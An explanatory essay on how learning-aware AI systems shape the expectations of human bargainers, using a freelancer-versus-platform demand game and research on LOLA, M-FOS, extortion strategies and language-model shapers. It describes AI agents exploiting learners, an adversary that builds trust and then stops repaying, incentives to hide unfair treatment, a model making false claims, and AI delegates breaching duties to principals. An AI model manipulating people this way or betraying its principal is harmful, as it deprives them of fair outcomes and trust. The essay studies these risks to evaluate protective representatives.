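# Learning-aware AI representatives for people who bargain with learning-aware opponents

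## Repeated bargaining between a person who learns and an AI that models the learning

Two sides bargain when both would gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. A buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen, but within some range of prices, every extra euro one gains is a euro the other loses. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats this as a game consisting of a set of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In repeated bargaining, the same players play the same game many times, as a worker and an employer do, or a shop and its supplier. Each round divides the available gains and gives each side some evidence about how the other will behave next time.

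Suppose one side is an AI system with a good model of how its human opponent learns. It can then choose its moves partly for their effect on her expectations, and accept a poor result this week so that she will settle for less in later weeks.

A principal is the person or organisation for whom an AI bargains. The AI that bargains for the human principal is her representative, and the AI on the other side is the opponent. The word "principal" comes from work such as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which describes a hypothetical case in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them, then deploy those systems against each other without agreeing on anything beforehand.

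### A freelancer and a platform

In an invented example, a freelancer and a platform's AI divide 10 units of money every week. Each demands either 6 or 4 without seeing the other's demand. If both demand 6, the total exceeds 10 and both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what it demanded, though 2 units go to waste if both demand 4. Game theorists call this a demand game. In the table, the freelancer's payoff comes first.

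| | Platform demands 4 | Platform demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Freelancer demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Freelancer demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If she demands 4, she gets 4 whatever the platform does. If she demands 6, she gets 6 when the platform demands 4 and nothing otherwise. Let q be her estimate of the probability that the platform will demand 4. Demanding 6 is then worth 6q on average, so she demands 6 when 6q > 4, that is, when q > 2/3, and demands 4 otherwise.

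She cannot observe q, so she estimates it as the fraction of weeks so far in which the platform has demanded 4. If it has done so in nine weeks out of twelve, her estimate is 0.75 and she demands 6. If the platform then demands 6 two weeks running, her estimate falls to nine out of fourteen, or about 0.64, and she drops to 4. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her, but she lowered her demand by following evidence that the platform's AI produced.

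### Two stable outcomes, and a quarrel over which

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The demand game has two equilibria in which both sides stick to a fixed demand. In the first, she demands 6 and the platform demands 4, and in the second the demands are swapped. If the platform is going to demand 6, her best reply is 4, since demanding 6 would get her nothing. But she prefers the first equilibrium, and the platform prefers the second.

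There is also an equilibrium in which each side randomly demands 4 with probability 2/3. This is the same threshold as before, because it is the only probability that leaves the other side indifferent between its two demands. The equilibrium is a poor one because each side averages 4, which it could have had by demanding 4 every week. On average, both sides make the higher demand and get nothing in one week out of nine, and both demand 4 and waste two units in four weeks out of nine.

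Playing the game every week widens the choice further, because any schedule that switches between the two fixed-demand equilibria is also stable: in each week, each side's demand is the best reply to the other's. They could take turns and average 5 each, or she could get 6 in one week out of ten and 4 in the rest. She can always secure 4 by asking for it, so the long-run stake in the example is the two units between 4 and 6, plus whatever she loses in weeks when both demand 6.

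The order of moves can settle the matter. In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) fixes its behaviour, and the other (the follower) sees this and gives its best reply. If the platform visibly binds itself to 6, the freelancer must choose between 4 and nothing. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can get when the follower gives its best reply, which is 6 here. The game is symmetric, so the freelancer would also get 6 if she led. If both bind themselves to 6, both get nothing, so a race to commit first is dangerous.

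### Why the prisoner's dilemma is a different problem

Much of the research on learning-aware AI uses another game, the prisoner's dilemma, and its results do not carry over to bargaining automatically. In that game each of two players either cooperates or defects. These are the payoffs that Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gave to pairs of learning programs:

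| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Defect** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (40 against 30) or defects (10 against 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

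Repetition can help players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. John Nash, commenting on their draft, described a strategy that is an equilibrium when both players use it and the game has no fixed end: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for good. Against this strategy, with Hutter's payoffs, a player who defects first gets 40 once and 10 a round from then on, instead of 30 a round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 30 ≥ 40(1 − δ) + 10δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

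A repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, some of which favor one player, but only one outcome is clearly cooperative. Both players would prefer it to the mutual defection they can otherwise expect, though sustaining it is hard.

Chicken is closer to bargaining. Two drivers head straight for each other; each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. Hutter's version changes a single number in each player's payoffs, the one for mutual defection:

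| Chicken | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Go straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Now P is worse than S, so the order is T > R > S > P, and the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. No move is best against everything. There are two equilibria with fixed moves, each driver prefers a different one, and what a driver should do depends on a belief about the other, exactly as with the freelancer. (On these numbers going straight pays when the chance that the other swerves is above 3/4.)

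In the same notation, with demanding 6 as going straight and demanding 4 as swerving, the demand game has payoffs T = 6, R = 4, S = 4 and P = 0. As in Chicken, each side does best by swerving if the other goes straight and going straight if the other swerves. The payoff order is also nearly the same, T > R = S > P, but the tie between R and S makes taking turns better than both sides demanding 4, with an average of 5 each instead of 4. In Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 30 each, more than the average of 20 they would get by taking turns. So when an experiment with Chicken ends in mutual swerving and counts that as the good outcome, the nearest counterpart for the freelancer is a fair rotation.

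Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.) They treat symmetric games, such as the demand game, as easier because every fairness standard that treats the players interchangeably leads to the same result, which in the demand game is an average of 5 each. In asymmetric games, fairness standards can lead to different results. In one of their examples, two people want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the better result for whoever comes off worse, and a coin toss between them maximises the product of the two expected payoffs. Two AIs trained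 on different principles can therefore choose different concerts. Real dealings between a freelancer and a platform are probably more like this example than the demand game, if only because a unit of money matters more to the freelancer.

Even when the fair split is obvious, one side may have no reason to agree to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that whether an agreement in Chicken benefits both players depends on what would have happened without it. If each driver expects to go straight while the other swerves, neither expects to gain from a coin toss. They add that a player can claim to expect this whether or not it really does. For the platform, taking turns is worth 5 a week, which is a loss if it expects the freelancer to give way and a gain if it expects her to hold out. Agreement therefore depends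 largely on what each side expects, and in repeated play those expectations come from learning.

### Naive learners, learning-aware players and shaping

A naive learner adjusts to what has worked so far and treats the other side as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a naive learning program as one that changes its policy at each step to raise its own expected return, assuming the other player's policy stays fixed. The freelancer is a naive learner in the same sense. Her rule of counting past demands and playing the best reply has a long history in game theory as fictitious play, and Foerster and colleagues note that such methods model the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's learning. She tracks how often the platform has demanded 4 but doesn't consider whether it makes those demands because she is counting.

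A learning-aware player considers how its moves change what the other side will learn to do, and evaluates a move by what it will earn after the other side has learned from it. Programs do this by calculation or by long practice against learners. Shaping is choosing moves for their effect on the other side's learning as well as for their immediate payoff. A learner is shapeable if the way it adapts lets another player lead it to outcomes that favour that other player.

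When two naive learners play Chicken, the winner is close to random. Hutter found that one learns always to go straight and the other always to swerve, and that small differences in their starting parameters determine which does which. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same with two copies of a small language model. Each of ten training runs settled into one equilibrium or the other, and across the runs each player averaged 2.00 points a round. The researchers then replaced one player with a shaper, a copy of the model that kept a running tally of past moves and updated itself only after its opponent had updated several times. The shaper earned 2.98 points a round and its opponent 1.01, so their combined score barely changed, but the shaper now won every time instead of about half the time.

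In the freelancer's terms, that is the difference between 6 in half of all possible histories and 4 in every one of them.

Shaping can also leave the learner better off. In Stag Hunt, a game where both players do best if both take the same risk, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, but when a shaper replaced one of them, both players got about 3.96. The harm comes from conflict over how to split the gains. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can exploit a cooperator, their shaper got 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, a tenth of what the opponent would have received from mutual defection. These results come from one modest-sized model playing games with two moves and no conversation.

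A learner can be exploited even if it never changes its own parameters. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work out its opponent's strategy during a 100-round game and adapt to it. They then froze the model's parameters, so that it could learn only by adapting within a game, and trained a second agent against it in the prisoner's dilemma. The second agent learned to extort the frozen model, drawing it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share. The frozen model was exploitable because it was quick to find the best reply. All the learners in these experiments were programs, and how far people resemble them is an empirical question, but the freelancer's rule has the same weakness, because whoever controls the record she learns from can influence what she will accept.

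She could let an AI representative make the weekly demand for her, one that models the platform's AI as that AI has been modelling her. The representative would recognise two weeks of 6 as a possible attempt to shape her expectations for later gain, and it might try to shape the platform's AI in turn. The platform would no longer face a naive learner and could change its AI in response. Can an AI bargaining in her place protect her share?

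## How a learning-aware player shapes a learner

### Three rounds without income

Suppose the freelancer has a record of ten rounds, and the platform demanded 4 in eight of them. Her estimate q is 0.8, above the threshold of 2/3, so she demands 6. A platform that takes her behaviour as fixed will demand 4, because demanding 6 as well would earn it nothing. This can continue indefinitely, with 6 for her and 4 for the platform.

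A learning-aware platform can demand 6 anyway. Both sides then get nothing, but her record changes. After one such round her estimate is 8/11, or 0.73, and she still demands 6. After two it is 8/12, or 2/3, where both demands are worth the same to her, and she demands 6 again, assuming she repeats her last demand in a tie. After three it is 8/13, or 0.62, and she drops to 4. The platform has forgone 4 units in each of three rounds, 12 in all. From then on it gets 6 a round instead of 4, so it recovers the 12 units in six rounds and profits from the seventh.

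Her rule doesn't return her to her earlier choice, because the platform keeps demanding 6 while it collects. By the time the platform breaks even, her estimate is 8/19, or 0.42, and she has lost 30 units, 18 in the three rounds when she got nothing instead of 6 and 12 in the six rounds when she got 4 instead of 6.

How much the platform loses in this campaign depends on how much evidence she already has. If the platform demanded 4 in k of n rounds, it must demand 6 in more than 1.5k − n further rounds before she gives way. A freelancer who has seen 80 demands of 4 in 100 rounds has the same estimate of 0.8, but she holds out for 21 rounds, and the platform forgoes 84 units. In a conflict of m rounds, the platform loses 4m units, and it gains 2 in every round afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if the relationship lasts more than 3m rounds, including the conflict. On a 52-week contract,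 the platform gains if she gives way within 17 weeks.

All this assumes that the platform knows her rule and her record. A program that shapes a real learner may have to work without that knowledge.

### The gradient of a naive learner and of LOLA

Most learning programs don't count and then jump to the best reply. They store a strategy as a list of numbers, called parameters, and adjust it a little at a time. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of players 1 and 2, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for player 1's expected payoff. The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how fast V₁ rises as each of player 1's own parameters increases. A naive learner takes a small step of size α in that direction:

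θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The calculation holds θ₂ fixed, although player 2 is taking a step too.

Foerster and colleagues changed what the learner tries to increase. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), works on V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the payoff after player 2 has taken one naive step Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is player 2's step size. For a small step this is approximately

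V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

which is the present payoff plus the change that player 2's step will bring. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₂₁V₁)ᵀ Δθ₂ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

The first term is the naive gradient. The middle term lets player 1 anticipate player 2's next step and prepare for it, treating that step as fixed. The last term lets player 1 shape the step. Player 2's step depends on θ₁, so player 1 can change its direction, and this term weights each change by its effect on player 1's payoff.

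The demand game is small enough to write out in full. Let a be the probability that the platform demands 6, and b the probability that the freelancer does. The platform's expected payoff is 4 + 2a − 6ab and hers is 4 + 2b − 6ab. If she learns by small naive steps, her next one is Δb = η(2 − 6a). The platform's gradient then has these parts:

| Term | In the demand game | With a = 0.5, b = 0.4, η = 0.1 |
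|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | 2 − 6b | −0.4 |
| Anticipation | −6η(2 − 6a) | +0.6 |
| Shaping | 36ηa | +1.8 |
| Sum | | +2.0 |

A naive platform in this position would demand 6 slightly less often, while a learning-aware one would demand it more often, mostly because of the shaping term. That term is never negative here, because demanding 6 more often always pushes her next step downwards, and any fall in b is good for the platform.

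Foerster and colleagues left the anticipation term out of their learning rule, LOLA. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues kept both the anticipation and shaping terms and separated their effects. They found that LookAhead, a learner with anticipation but no shaping, mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA learners reach tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. So predicting the other side's next step was not enough to produce cooperation, and the learner also had to account for its own influence on that step.

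However, LOLA looks only one step ahead, and the three-round campaign requires a player that will accept losses through several of its opponent's learning steps. Closer to the start of the example, where the freelancer demands 6 nine times in ten and the platform twice in ten, the three terms with η = 0.1 are −3.4, −0.48 and +0.72, so LOLA gives way much as a naive learner would. LOLA also has to assume a particular learning rule for its opponent.

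### A game whose rounds are whole episodes

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided both limits by building a second game on top of the first. The inner game is the ordinary repeated game, and an episode is one complete run of it. In the outer game, each episode counts as a single round. Their method, M-FOS, works like this:

1. Both players begin with random strategies for the inner game.
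2. They play one episode.
3. The opponent updates its strategy by its own learning rule.
4. M-FOS takes the two strategies from the last episode as input and outputs the complete strategy it will use in the next one.
5. After 100 episodes, the program adds up M-FOS's payoffs from all of them. A standard trial-and-error method adjusts the rule used in step 4 so as to raise this total, and a new outer game begins.

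The procedure contains no equation for the opponent's learning. M-FOS learns from practice how its strategies change a learner, and because it maximises the total over 100 episodes, it can lose the first few if doing so raises that total. This takes a great deal of practice, with thousands of games running in parallel. In the two-move games, the researchers also gave M-FOS direct access to the opponent's strategy. The only game in which it had to work from observed behaviour was a larger one, where two players collect coins on a grid.

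Lu and colleagues tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 0 and the other scores −3.

| Pairing | Learning-aware player | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | – | −1.98 |
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |

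M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative. It then switches back and forth between a strategy that rewards cooperation on poor terms and one that simply defects. The learner's small steps never catch up with these switches, and it ends below −2, a score it could have guaranteed by always defecting. (That result came from the better of two training methods. The other gave M-FOS −0.745 and the naive learner −1.69.)

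In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner scored only 0.16 lower against M-FOS than against another naive learner, since two naive learners already do about as badly as mutual defection. Against LOLA, it scored 0.46 higher. A naive learner may therefore have little to lose from being shaped in this game, and something to gain. The loss was larger in Chicken, a bargaining game, where two naive learners averaged about zero, but M-FOS gained 0.97 against a naive learner, which lost 1.03.

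To test whether slow learning explained these results, Lu and colleagues built an opponent that sees the strategy M-FOS is about to use and works out the best reply before the episode starts. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation. If such an opponent cooperated throughout, it would score about −1.58, which is poor but better than the −2 it would get by defecting. The opponent is a Stackelberg follower. Because it always gives the best reply, the leader, M-FOS, can choose terms just good enough to be worth accepting. The strategy M-FOS learned was close to one that two physicists had described ten years earlier.

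### Extortion by a fixed strategy

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. The strategies that do this, called zero-determinant strategies, can depend only on the previous round's moves. An extortion strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that makes its user's gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of the other player's gain.

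*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tests an extortionate program. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3, and mutual defection gives each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The program defects in the first round. After that, it cooperates with probability 0.692 if both players cooperated in the previous round, and with probability 0.538 if it defected and the other player cooperated. If the other player defected, it always defects.

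If the other player always cooperates, the share x of rounds in which the program cooperates settles where x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), which gives x = 0.636. The program then averages 3 × 0.636 + 5 × 0.364 = 3.73, and the other player averages 3 × 0.636 = 1.91. The program gets 2.73 more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and the other player gets 0.91 more, a ratio of three to one. If the other player always defects, both get 1.

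However the other player behaves, the program's payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the other player's does. A learner that only tries to raise its own payoff therefore ends up cooperating fully and gets 1.91, well short of the 3 it would get if both players cooperated. The program never learns and doesn't model its opponent. Its designer did the shaping in advance by choosing a strategy against which the learner's best reply is to cooperate fully. But Lu and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows an extortioner can change its strategy could punish it until it does.

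In the freelancer's game, the platform can extort her simply by always demanding 6, without carefully chosen probabilities. If she demands 4 in a fraction c of the weeks, she averages 4c and the platform averages 6c, so she gets two units for every three the platform gets, whatever she does.

### Language models that shape each other

M-FOS produces a whole strategy at each outer round, which is impractical for large models. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) merged the outer and inner players into a single network with two kinds of memory. The network needs memory of the current episode to play a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat, and memory of earlier episodes to follow how the opponent is learning.

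ShapeLLM, a method Garcia Segura and colleagues introduced in October 2025, puts both kinds of memory into a language model's prompt. Before each move, the shaper receives the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each combination has occurred. The shaper updates on its total payoff from five twenty-round episodes, while its opponent updates after each episode. The model was gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters.

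In the prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, training went through three phases. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses one if they don't. Two naive learners finished near zero in this game, while the shaper won 0.99 points a round.

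These two victims were making mistakes. The first could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting, and the second could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin. A better learner, or just a more stubborn one, could have avoided most of the loss. The loser in Chicken, which got 1.01 a round, could not have avoided its loss this way, because it was already giving the best reply to an opponent that went straight. Likewise, once the platform is sure to demand 6, the freelancer who accepts 4 can't get more by improving how she learns from week to week.

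The shaper's advantage does not seem to come merely from having a fuller record. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a tally of the current episode. In Chicken, that learner averaged 2.60 against its opponent's 1.38. But when they changed the labels of the opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's starting behaviour, the better-informed learner lost every run and got 1.00 against 3.00. The full shaping method won from that same starting point. It also won against opponents that began by swerving roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper's average never fell below 2.95.

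Later work has moved to a different learning rule, Advantage Alignment, which drops LOLA's costly second derivatives. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted it to a language model with seven billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B. The "advantage" of a move is how much better it turned out than the player could have expected. Where ordinary training strengthens a move at time t in proportion to the player's own advantage A¹ₜ, the new rule uses

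A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here A² is player 2's advantage, γ discounts distant rounds, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum measures how well player 1 has done lately. The rule strengthens moves that benefit player 2 when player 1 has done well, and moves that hurt player 2 when player 1 has done badly. Player 1 therefore learns to reciprocate from payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same rule to investment policy.

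The games Piche and colleagues used are closer to bargaining than the ones above. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins in each round. Each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. Each player sends one message, then states how many coins they want. When the researchers trained a naive learner against a frozen copy of Advantage Alignment's agent, the learner ended up cooperating, because the agent punished greedy proposals and returned to cooperation when the other side did. But against an easily led player, trained only to maximise the joint total, the agent took the larger share, with 44.9 a round to the other player's 37.1.

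Piche and colleagues also trained a naive learner against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. The learner began to make false claims, such as that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the unfavourable splits that followed. This is exploitation but not shaping, because the larger model was not learning. A language model can evidently lose a negotiation in ways that the theory of learning does not cover. The method for training the reciprocating agent is not yet reliable, because two of eight training runs produced greedy agents and attempts with a different model family, Olmo, broke down.

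### Experiments on people

People are not gradient learners, and some would rather lose money than accept bad terms. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them that their opponent was a program. Each round paid both players €0.30 if they both cooperated and €0.10 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got €0.50 and the other player got nothing. Some students faced an extortion strategy and others a generous one. Both strategies make cooperation the student's best reply, but the generous one never earns more than the student.

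The extortion programs earned more than the people who played them. But people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. As a result, the strongly extortionate program earned €0.192 a round, less than the strongly generous program's €0.237.

Refusing to cooperate was expensive. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10% less with the strong extortioner cost a student €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. Excluding the €10 that everyone received for attending, students who faced this program made about €0.13 a round. Had they cooperated fully, they would have made about €0.19 and the program about €0.37. By refusing, they gave up a third of their potential earnings and roughly halved the program's income.

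Refusing a deal gives the freelancer less leverage than it gave the student. When the platform demands 6 and she refuses to settle for 4, she loses 4 and the platform loses 6. The platform therefore loses 1.5 for each unit she gives up, whereas the program lost about 2.6 for each unit a student gave up.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the students had resisted because they thought they might be playing a person, or because 60 rounds were too few to learn which choices earned more points. They ran the same strong strategies on 256 students, telling half of them that the opponent was a computer and extending some games to 500 rounds. With both changes together, the extortion program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. Students' cooperation with the extortion program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Neither change alone put the extortion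 program ahead. The two programs did about equally well over 60 rounds when students were told they were playing a computer, and the generous one earned more over 500 rounds when they weren't told.

The conditions that removed resistance also apply to the freelancer. She knows she is dealing with a machine, and she deals with it for a long time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may demand fairness from another person but not from a program. However, the students played for small stakes, and some never became more cooperative even in the long games. Someone whose rent depends on the outcome might give in sooner or care more about fairness.

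Experiments in which people try to extort each other help to show when resistance works. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroy cooperation. This is discouraging for the freelancer, because a split of 6 for the platform and 4 for her is an equilibrium of the demand game.

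In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace others. Those who used their stronger position to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not, and their weaker partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A platform that can give the work to somebody else has similar power.

Resistance can also fail because the extortioner has a reason to ignore it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players competed for a €10 bonus. Partners punished extortioners by defecting, which also reduced the partners' own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players did, but the bonus made extortion profitable. An AI whose owner rewards it for beating the other side might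 be just as hard to discipline.

All these programs and people used strategies that nobody had fitted to the victim. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted theirs. They trained a neural network on data from ordinary play to predict people's choices, trained an adversary against that network by reinforcement learning, and then tested the adversary on new people. Because the adversary practised against the network, their method answers the objection to M-FOS that no person will sit through thousands of practice games.

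In the simplest task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, each of which might hide a small reward. The adversary decided before each choice where the rewards would be, but had to assign exactly 25 to each square over the whole task. It still got 157 people to pick its target square 70% of the time. It placed rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The fit to human learning mattered, since an adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, reached only 58% in simulations of human choice.

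A trust game came closer to a negotiation. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own income repaid people generously at first, especially those who had invested little. Once they trusted it, it cut its repayments sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between its earnings and the investors', so the same technique can serve a person's interests if the adversary's owner wants it to.

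People in the choice task had little to resent, because the adversary never appeared as an opponent making an unfair demand and they couldn't see the rewards they missed on the other square. Hilbe's students, by contrast, repeatedly met defection when they cooperated. Resistance seems to depend on noticing unfair treatment, so an AI that learns from people's reactions has an incentive to make such treatment hard to notice. Even among the crude programs, the mildly extortionate one earned more than the strongly extortionate one, €0.208 a round against €0.192.

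None of these experiments had people play a demand game against an AI trained to shape them, so the size of the effect in bargaining is a guess. The evidence supports a limited claim that people can be shaped. Many will move in the direction a program has chosen, some will give up earnings to resist, and fewer resist once they know they face a machine and have had time to learn which choices earn more. A freelancer who might refuse for 18 weeks of a 52-week contract is not worth shaping for the platform. But if the platform tried, she would go without income for all 18 weeks, and she would have to be willing to do so before she knew whether it would back down.

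## The case for a learning-aware representative, premise by premise

The proposal is to let a learning-aware AI bargain for the freelancer. It works for her alone and chooses its demands to raise her income over the whole relationship, even when that means she earns less this week.

### How much authority to hand over

An AI with full authority makes the demand each week, and the freelancer sees only the results. An adviser recommends a demand and leaves the choice to her. An AI that only warns alerts her when the platform's recent demands look like an attempt to shape her. The platform faces a different learner in each case. For example, an adviser may tell her to keep demanding 6 after two weeks without pay, but she may give way because she is the one who went unpaid.

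*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared similar arrangements in an experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and in each game the players could use one kind of help from a language model. A Delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. An Advisor recommended a move, and a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Coach's comments were the closest thing in the experiment to a warning. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the possible gains from trade. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62%, but this result is only suggestive because it is not statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons. The Advisor and the Coach made no measurable difference.

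Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to people changing, overriding or ignoring the advice. Time pressure probably contributed, since the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. Even so, 44% of participants wanted the Advisor for future games, and only 19% wanted the Delegate. However, the experiment measured how much the whole group gained, while the freelancer's problem is how the gains are divided. It also included no opponent trained to shape the other players.

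Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the closest published proposal for full authority in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They call for AI agents that users control, that run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud, and that act only in the user's interest. They base their case on loyalty and control. Participants at a retreat described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like* asked for more demonstrations of AI bargaining tools that directly benefit users.

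The opponent modelling comes mainly from the research on shaping. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) adds a negotiating agent that uses a language model to simulate the opponent, based on the opponent's behaviour so far. The prompt includes an instruction to assume the best outcome for the agent's own side where the record is unclear, which is risky against an opponent that controls the record. None of these proposals combines delegation with a model of how the opponent learns. The learning-aware representative combines parts of these proposals, and the evidence for it covers only the separate parts.

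### The argument and what would refute it

The case for the design has four premises:

1. An AI can shape people at a profit.
2. A learning-aware representative is harder to shape than its principal.
3. The representative pursues the principal's interests.
4. The other side's response to the representative does not cancel the gain.

If all four premises hold, a person who bargains repeatedly with such an AI does better by delegating to a representative that costs less than it saves.

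The experiments on people partly support the claim that shaping them is profitable. A direct test would have some people play a demand game against an AI trained to shape them, and others play against an AI that simply gives its best reply. If the shaper earned no more than the other AI, because people held out too long or quit, people would not need a defense against shaping.

A representative should count as "harder to shape" only if it earns more against a shaper than the freelancer would have earned herself. One that demands 6 every week whatever happens is impossible to shape, but it gets nothing from a platform that does the same. A trial in which the representative earned less than the freelancer would have would count against the design. A trial in which a simple program with no model of the opponent did just as well would also count against it, because the learning-awareness would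 then add nothing.

An ordinary language model may be a poor starting point. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that frontier models routinely give up contested positions after limited resistance, and attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness in cooperative conversation. With further training, a model with four billion parameters performed nearly as well as much larger GPT models, and better in some settings. It seems developers can train models to stay steady under pressure, but they have to do it deliberately.

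A representative can be skilled without being loyal. Agreements that the freelancer would have refused, had she known what her representative knew, would be evidence against its loyalty. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) already provides some evidence against the loyalty of AI representatives. In its tests, 48% of the agreements that 17 open-weight models reached breached at least one duty to the principal.

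The platform's response is the hardest part to test, because a trial has to run until both sides have stopped adapting. A representative might do well for a month and then face an AI built to beat it, or the platform might refuse to deal with it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, the user's AI agent and a platform that bargain over the value of automated work in the user's account. If the platform controls access and the talks fail, it can block the agent, and the user and the agent lose that value. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the user and the agent can carry on without the platform's consent, which strengthens their bargaining position. A representative's effect on the freelancer's income therefore depends partly on whether the law protects that right, however well the representative models learning.

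### A faster learner is cheaper to shape

The platform's AI can update after every round, so it is tempting to think that the freelancer just needs an AI that learns as quickly. Her own counting rule shows the mistake, because it becomes slower as her record grows. In all three cases below she begins with the same estimate, 0.8:

| Rounds in which the platform has demanded 4 | Rounds of conflict before she gives way | Units the platform forgoes | Further rounds to recover them |
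|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 of 10 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 80 of 100 | 21 | 84 | 42 |

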